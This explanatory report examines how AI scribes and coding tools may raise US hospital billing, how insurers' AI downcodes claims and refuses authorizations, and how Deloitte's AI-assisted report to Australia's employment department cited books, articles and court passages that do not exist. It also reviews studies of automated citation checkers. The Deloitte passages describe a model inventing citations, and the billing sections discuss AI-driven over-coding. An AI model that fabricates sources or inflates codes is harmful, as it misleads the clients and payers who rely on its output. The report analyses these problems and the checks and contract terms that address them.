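Trilliant Health, a research company that advises hospitals, insurers and drugmakers, examined outpatient visits at six large health systems that had announced the use of AI scribes. The share of visits billed at higher levels rose between 2018 and 2024, according to the company's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*. An interview in Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?* confirms that the share rose at all six systems. But the guidelines for coding visits have also changed in recent years, so the rise can't all be attributed to scribes.

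Trilliant's researchers think the cause is probably fuller documentation. They argue that fraud would have required a conspiracy, either between software companies or between doctors at unrelated health systems. I don't find this argument convincing against the milder charge of over-coding, because hospitals that face the same payment rules and buy similar software can all start coding more generously without coordinating.

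Estimates of the extra revenue from scribes differ widely. HIT Consultant (2026) describes a study of five academic medical centres in which clinicians with scribes saw 1.7% more visits and each brought in about $167 more per month. That sum seems to cover only the extra visits. One health system that used Suki's scribe billed more visits at the two highest levels and gained $1,004 per clinician per month. Another seller advertises a gain of $13,000 a year, or about $1,083 a month. The sellers' figures may come from their most successful customers, but they also suggest that billing visits at higher levels can bring in much more than extra visits do.

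A study at the University of California, San Francisco found that doctors who adopted AI scribes had 2.8% more patient encounters. Insurers denied adopters' claims at the same rate as other doctors' claims. This could mean that the scribes' notes were accurate, or that insurers' checks missed the errors in them. The study covered volunteers at a single health system, and its lead author, A Jay Holmgren, says it is still unclear how much of the gain came from extra services and how much from coding.

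### Accurate claims can still cost more

If payment rates reflect older, less complete coding, total spending can rise even when the hospital's AI never adds a false diagnosis and the insurer's AI never makes a mistake.

Suppose 1,000 patients have the same operation. Half have a complication and cost the hospital $14,000 each, and the other half cost $10,000 each, so the total cost is $12 million. Hospital staff record only 300 of the 500 complications, so the other 200 patients with complications fall into the lower payment tier and raise its average cost to $11,143. If the insurer pays the average cost in each tier, its payments exactly cover the hospital's costs.

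The hospital then installs AI that finds all 500 complications:

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the lower tier, at $11,143 | 700 | 500 |
| Patients in the higher tier, at $14,000 | 300 | 500 |
| Hospital's costs | $12 million | $12 million |
| Insurer's payments | $12 million | $12.57 million |

The insurer now pays 4.8% more for the same care. A perfect checker would pass every claim, because every code is correct. To bring spending back to $12 million, the insurer has to cut the lower rate to $10,000, the true cost of a simple case. Real insurers negotiate rates rather than setting them at cost, but the same thing can happen whenever a rate is based on old coding habits.

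The insurer also pays for its checking, and the hospital pays for its coding software. Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026) reports that the venture investor Bob Kocher expects AI to make US health spending grow faster because the system already rewards additional services and coding. Hughes (2026) reports in *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says* that Medicare's administrator, Mehmet Oz, also expects AI billing to raise costs at first but predicts savings later.

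### Insurers' automatic cuts

Insurers have begun to respond with automatic payment cuts. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) describes these responses, drawing partly on a January 2026 workshop with leaders of hospitals, insurers, technology companies and federal agencies. Some insurers use algorithms to find doctors who bill for an unusually high number of complex visits and then lower their billing codes. Others compare each practice with similar ones or pay less for certain additions to a bill.

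Comparing hospitals would quickly pick out a hospital system where the anaemia code had jumped from 2.9% to 23.5%. But it has the same weaknesses as comparing law firms' hours, since some hospitals take harder cases and all of them may over-code. The American Hospital Association complains that insurers often make such cuts without reading the medical record and often reverse them on appeal, but it gives no figures for either claim.

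Cutting rates for every hospital also lowers payments to those that don't use coding AI. Suppose two hospitals each treat 1,000 patients like those in the example, and only one uses the AI. To bring total payments back to the original $24 million, the insurer cuts all its rates by 2.3%. The hospital with AI still receives about $280,000 more than before, while the other receives about $280,000 less, although its coding hasn't changed. According to the Peterson Health Technology Institute, hospitals without these tools are more often small, rural or independent.

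If an insurer downcodes a claim without adding a fine, the hospital risks little by adding doubtful diagnoses, just as a law firm risks little by billing doubtful entries. The US government can impose large penalties for false claims to Medicare, and Trilliant's researchers suggest fear of these penalties may be one reason doctors used to code too little.

The Peterson Health Technology Institute calls the insurers' methods "not well documented", and neither it nor the Blue Cross studies give a detection rate or false-alarm rate for any of them. An insurer could estimate both rates by having doctors read the records behind a random sample of claims, including claims that its AI did not flag. Until it does, a fall in payments could mean that the AI is catching inflated claims or that the insurer is refusing to pay for real illness.

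Several insurers have paused, delayed or withdrawn such policies after opposition from doctors and state regulators. In 2026, legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills to restrict downcoding by AI.

### Refusals that few people appeal

Figures on wrongful refusals are better for prior authorization, although they don't separate AI decisions from human ones. Insurers initially refuse about one request in ten. In Medicare Advantage, patients or their doctors appeal 12% of refusals, and insurers overturn 82% of the refusals that are appealed.

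The 82% success rate applies only to refusals that people appeal. Out of 1,000 refusals, 120 are appealed and about 98 of those appeals succeed. Nobody tests the other 880. Most of them may be justified if people appeal only when they have a strong case, but many may be wrong if people give up because an appeal takes too much time. The share of all refusals that would be overturned on appeal could be anywhere from 10% to 98%.

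A successful appeal also doesn't always mean the first decision was unreasonable. The doctor may have left out a test result and supplied it later. But even a refusal caused by missing paperwork can harm the patient by delaying needed treatment.

The low appeal rate gives insurers an incentive to refuse valid claims, much as hospitals have an incentive to over-code. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses treatments that cost $1,000 each, patients appeal 12% of the refusals, and every appeal succeeds. The insurer saves an average of $880 per treatment, before the cost of handling appeals. If it only has to approve the treatment after losing, it pays no penalty for the mistake. An AI that writes appeals could reduce this incentive by making more refusals worth contesting.

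### Cheaper rounds, but more of them

Each prior authorization request costs the insurer an estimated $40 to $50 and the provider $20 to $30. AI should lower these costs, but it also makes additional requests, questions and appeals cheaper.

If a round costs the two sides $70 in total and AI halves this to $35, a request that used to take one round and now takes three will cost them $105, which is 50% more than before.

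Participants at the institute's workshop reported seeing such "bot wars", in which automated exchanges multiply the messages about a single request. One provider said bots "don't get tired of asking questions". These are anecdotes, and the institute doesn't estimate how common the exchanges are. It says there is no evidence yet that faster processing lowers the average cost per claim once the cost of the AI is included.

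Neither side can easily be the first to stop using AI, because a hospital that stops using it for appeals will accept more refusals, and an insurer that stops using it to check claims will probably pay more doubtful ones. Hannah Neprash, a health economist at the University of Minnesota, calls the billing version of this contest the "AI coding wars".

### Payment rules and evidence

Wennberg and colleagues recommend tying payment for severe illness to clinical indicators and treatment. If this meant paying the extra $2,000 for anaemia only after a transfusion, hospitals would not receive it for patients whom doctors rightly treated with iron, and would have a reason to transfuse patients who don't need it. Such a rule would also conflict with the official coding guidelines, which allow hospitals to code a diagnosis that required only evaluation or monitoring.

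Haemoglobin results would be a better test, because neither side's AI generates them. The insurer could pay the higher rate if haemoglobin had fallen below a level both sides had agreed on and staff had responded with more than routine care. Ericson already takes a similar approach, and wouldn't ask a doctor to consider the diagnosis because of routine blood counts alone. The hospital would have to send the results with the claim.

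Trilliant's researchers suggest that insurers could use the detailed records from AI scribes to audit claims. The scribe's note is itself AI-made, but a recording of the visit would be independent evidence of what the doctor and patient discussed. However, the recording would expose private conversations to the insurer, and it wouldn't show whether a blood test was right.

Participants at the workshop also proposed that insurers publish their medical policies in a form that software can read. A doctor's AI could then check what evidence a request needs before sending it. According to the pharmacy company Optum Rx's own results, one pilot at Cleveland Clinic led to 68% fewer denials for missing information and 88% fewer appeals. Published rules could also make gaming easier, as billing guidelines can for law firms.

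Federal rules give Medicare Advantage and several other kinds of plan until January 2027 to let doctors' systems look up prior authorization requirements and receive decisions electronically. This will help most with simple requests and missing paperwork, but it won't make requirements consistent across insurers. More than 5,000 procedure codes need prior authorization from at least one of four major insurers, and only 3% of those codes need it from all four.

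Changing the rates addresses the rise in spending that comes from accurate coding, which better checking can't prevent. The workshop's participants generally supported price adjustments. In the short term, insurers could pay less for the highest visit levels at practices whose coding had suddenly become more intensive. Later, they could recalculate the rates for whole groups of services to reflect how AI has changed coding. Requiring disclosure when AI helped to code a claim would make this easier and supply the data that the Blue Cross studies lacked.

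Medicare is also running a trial of AI checking called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has historically not used prior authorization. The trial introduces it, with help from AI, for a limited set of services with a high risk of waste. A fall in spending wouldn't be enough to show that the trial works, because wrongful refusals also save money. Medicare would need to have doctors review a sample of approvals and refusals, including refusals nobody appealed, and to count the cost of the extra requests.

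## Deloitte's faulty report to the Australian government, and contract terms for AI-made work

Insurers and clients of law firms mainly check what they are charged. In 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had a problem with the work it bought, a report in which the consultancy Deloitte cited books and articles that don't exist. The case shows what an ordinary review by a buyer's staff can miss, but not how well an AI check works, because the department isn't known to have used one.

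### The invented references

The department hired Deloitte in December 2024 to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, which includes the IT system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte had to compare the system's code with the law and official policy. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The final report is dated 4 July 2025.

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, told Fortune (2025) that he had alerted the media to the errors. On 22 August, a journalist from the Australian Financial Review sent the department a list, which appears in letters that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released:

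- Deloitte cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither exists.
- It cited an article by Carolyn Adams that also appears not to exist.
- It gave an article by Terry Carney the wrong title, and the journalist pointed out that Carney's argument didn't fit the point Deloitte used it for.

Five days later the journalist sent more. Deloitte had attributed two sentences to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a judge's orders in Amato v Commonwealth, a case about welfare debts. The orders don't contain those sentences or any paragraphs with those numbers. In three places, Deloitte had also given the case the citation of an unrelated migration case.

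### What Deloitte disclosed

Deloitte explains in a letter released by the Department of Finance that the employment department had agreed to a ChatGPT-based tool, run on the department's own systems, for analysing the code. Just before delivery, Deloitte's team also used AI to shorten a summary of the Amato case and to complete and format the citations. The tools were ChatGPT and an in-house assistant built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. A model asked to complete a citation may invent the missing details.

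The two sides had discussed the risks of the code analysis, but the errors came from this clerical work. Deloitte acknowledged that its staff had broken its policy on telling clients about AI use.

Deloitte's explanations also changed. On 22 August it proposed telling the press that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". On 2 September it told the finance department that AI had caused the errors and that the employment department already knew this. The employment department replied that Deloitte had never told it. Deloitte also wrote in September that staff had reviewed the AI's output and missed some errors, but in its October apology Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

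Deloitte repaid the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the original price. The employment department demanded this sum in a letter, and according to the Australian Greens, the finance department gave the same figure at a Senate hearing. The $290,000 that Fortune reported is the price of the whole report in US dollars.

Deloitte maintains that the errors didn't affect its findings. According to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), Deloitte delivered a corrected version in September 2025, and the department replaced it with another in February 2026.

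### What the department checked

Department staff looked at the footnotes before accepting the report. Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations include a list of 12 "formatting issues" that an official sent to Deloitte on 1 July, nine of which were broken links. The invented books and articles had no links in the published report, so clicking on every link wouldn't have exposed them.

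After the errors became public, staff looked up the references one by one. They listed about 140 entries for the final report and marked about a third for review. For roughly half of those, they couldn't find the source or concluded that it didn't exist. Most of the other marked entries referred to real documents but had wrong or outdated details.

This check was imperfect too. Deloitte had repeatedly cited an ombudsman's report as No. 3 of 2017 instead of No. 2, and the staff marked the wrong number for review in three footnotes but passed it in two others. A program that compares each reference with a catalogue entry would at least give the same result for identical references.

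Different errors call for different checks:

| Error | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Books that don't exist | The publisher's catalogue |
| Article with the wrong title | The journal's table of contents |
| Invented quotation | The court's published orders |
| Citation of an unrelated case | A search for the case number |
| Article that doesn't support the point | Reading the article |

Only the last check requires much judgement. The others compare the report with outside evidence, so they don't share the producer's blind spots. Asking a second model whether a reference seems plausible is a much weaker check. Crawford is a real expert in the field and has published with the publisher Deloitte named, so the invented books could seem plausible to the second model for the same reasons the producer invented them.

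None of these checks tests the main part of Deloitte's job, which was to establish whether the code followed the law.

### How accurate are automated citation checkers?

Three studies measured both how often checkers catch bad references and how often they wrongly flag good ones. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested checkers on about 1,100 references, just over half of them fake, mostly to machine-learning papers. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used 3,356 references from real manuscripts, including 467 bad ones. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five public tools on three documents with 104 references, 33 of them bad.

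| Checker | Study | Bad references flagged | Good references flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | Kim and colleagues | 48% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, from memory | Kim and colleagues | 91% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | Kim and colleagues | 92% | 16% |
| Claude, free to use a lookup program | Kim and colleagues | 99% | 43% |
| Lookup program first, Claude for unresolved cases | Kim and colleagues | 99% | 4% |
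| GPT-5.2 | Shi and colleagues | 78% | 48% |
| The researchers' own search system | Shi and colleagues | 95% | 5% |
| HalluCiteChecker | Badalova and Mayr | 55% | 28% |
| RefChecker | Badalova and Mayr | 97% | 51% |

The two best results come from systems that search outside sources in a fixed order. When Claude could decide how to use the lookup program, it flagged ten times as many good references as when the program ran first and passed on only the cases it couldn't settle. Models with search tools tended to label a reference fake after one search found nothing, although every database leaves out some real papers. The 4% figure is probably optimistic, because the researchers developed the lookup program alongside the test.

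A reference that matches a catalogue entry therefore takes little judgement to check, but one with no entry takes more. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), a second AI with web search found that 8 of 75 references that a lookup system had classed as fabricated were real. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes a system that puts doubtful matches in an "unresolved" group. A buyer could then have a person check them.

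Artificial tests can hide false alarms. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the good references in a test set that Shi and colleagues built with computer-generated fakes, but nearly half of the good references from real manuscripts. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that its tool flagged 94 of 100 invented references, but the test included no genuine ones, so it couldn't measure false alarms.

How much a false-alarm rate matters depends on how many references are bad. Suppose a buyer had asked Claude to check Deloitte's 140 references from memory, and that all 46 the department marked for review were bad. At the rates in the table, Claude would have flagged about 42 of the bad references and 15 good ones. In a more typical report with three bad references, it would flag all three and 22 good ones, and the buyer's staff would soon learn to expect false alarms.

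Deloitte's report would also have been harder to check than these tests suggest. It cited many laws, court cases and government web pages, which academic databases often don't cover. Recent sources can also cause more false alarms when models work from memory. GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose from 41% to 76% on a set of newer papers, though Claude Sonnet 4.6's hardly changed.

Even so, a buyer could afford to check by hand. At five minutes each, looking up 140 references takes about 12 hours.

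### What contracts now require

Deloitte got the job through a government panel of approved management advisers. Department of Finance's *Schedule 6* (2025), a template for orders from that panel, gives agencies two options: ban AI from the job, or allow specified uses. Agencies don't have to use the template. If they do and they allow AI, the supplier must:

- name each AI system and describe its purpose, the extent of its use and the data it will handle
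- check the output for accuracy
- keep detailed records of the AI use and hand them over on request
- take full responsibility for the work, including any AI use by its own suppliers.

These terms would have required Deloitte to list the AI it used for citations. That might not have helped, since Deloitte's staff had already ignored an internal rule about telling the client. The right to see records may be more useful, because it gives the buyer some information the supplier normally keeps. An agency could use it to find out which footnotes an AI had completed, and look those up first.

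A contract can also specify what counts as a defect. HWL Ebsworth's *Rethinking contracts in the AI era* (2026), a presentation by an Australian law firm, suggests that suppliers promise that their work will contain no fabricated sources, however it is produced, and that a person will review it before delivery. The buyer could make this an acceptance test by withholding the last instalment until the supplier has provided a link to or copy of every source and the buyer has checked that the titles and authors match.

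*AI Deliverables and Liability*, a September 2026 guide from another law firm, Morgan Lewis, describes how the supplier and buyer can divide the remaining risk. The supplier is responsible for producing the work, which includes meeting the specification, using approved AI tools and testing the output. The buyer is responsible for the data and instructions it provides, for changes it makes after delivery and for using the work outside the agreed purpose. For example, the supplier is liable if AI-written code contains a security flaw on delivery, but the buyer bears the risk if it changes the code without testing it again. The firm says the market hasn't settled on one approach.

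### Caps and refunds

Under the Morgan Lewis approach, the supplier first corrects an ordinary defect or redoes the work, and the contract's general cap limits the supplier's liability. HWL Ebsworth points out that such caps often depend on the fees paid, which can be far less than the harm. If an agency pays A$440,000 for a report and loses A$5 million by acting on a false finding, the agency bears at least A$4.56 million of the loss under a cap equal to the fee.

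A supplier that must refund payment for faulty work has a financial reason to look for errors before delivery, but only if the errors are likely enough to be discovered. Suppose that looking up 140 references costs the supplier A$3,000, and that without this check the report will contain invented ones. A possible refund of A$97,587 makes the check worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is above about 3%.

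Deloitte's chance of being caught was fairly high, because the department published the report and experts in the field could read it. Many companies keep their consultants' reports private, so they can't count on an outside academic to find the errors. Errors also damage the supplier's reputation, but only if someone notices them.

### Has a buyer accepted what its AI passed?

If the department had paid after its own AI check passed the report, Deloitte might argue that the department had inspected and accepted the work, errors included. The department might reply that Deloitte had promised accurate work and that missing the errors in an inspection doesn't cancel the promise. No well-known court ruling or official guidance covers how an AI check affects this argument. Neither the AI clauses in the Australian template nor Morgan Lewis mentions checks by the buyer's AI.

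Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the basis of most US states' sales law, a buyer can claim for defects in goods it has already accepted, but only if it tells the seller within a reasonable time after it discovered the defect or should have discovered it. These rules cover goods, so they wouldn't apply directly to a consultancy report. A court that used a similar test would have to decide what a buyer with an AI checker should have discovered.

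If the buyer's AI passed the work, that could help the buyer by suggesting that the defect was hard to find. It could also help the supplier, if a simple catalogue search would have revealed the defect and the buyer relied on a model's memory instead. The buyer's position is probably worst if its AI flagged the defect and nobody read the warning, because the AI's records would show that the buyer had the information. This could easily happen with a checker that raises many false alarms.

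The Deloitte case is somewhat encouraging for buyers, because the department recovered money after it had accepted and published the report. The department argued that the final payment depended on the report meeting professional standards. But Deloitte had admitted the errors, and no court considered the claim.

Morgan Lewis suggests excluding the supplier's liability for losses that result from the buyer's failure to carry out a review required by the contract. Under such a term, a buyer that runs an AI check when the contract requires a human review could lose its claim, even if the AI is more accurate than a human reviewer.

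The buyer and supplier can settle much of this in the contract. They can agree that a pass from the buyer's AI doesn't count as acceptance, name the person who can accept the work, and set a period for reporting defects found later. In return, the supplier could reasonably ask the buyer to share the AI's warnings promptly, so that the supplier can correct the work before anyone relies on it.
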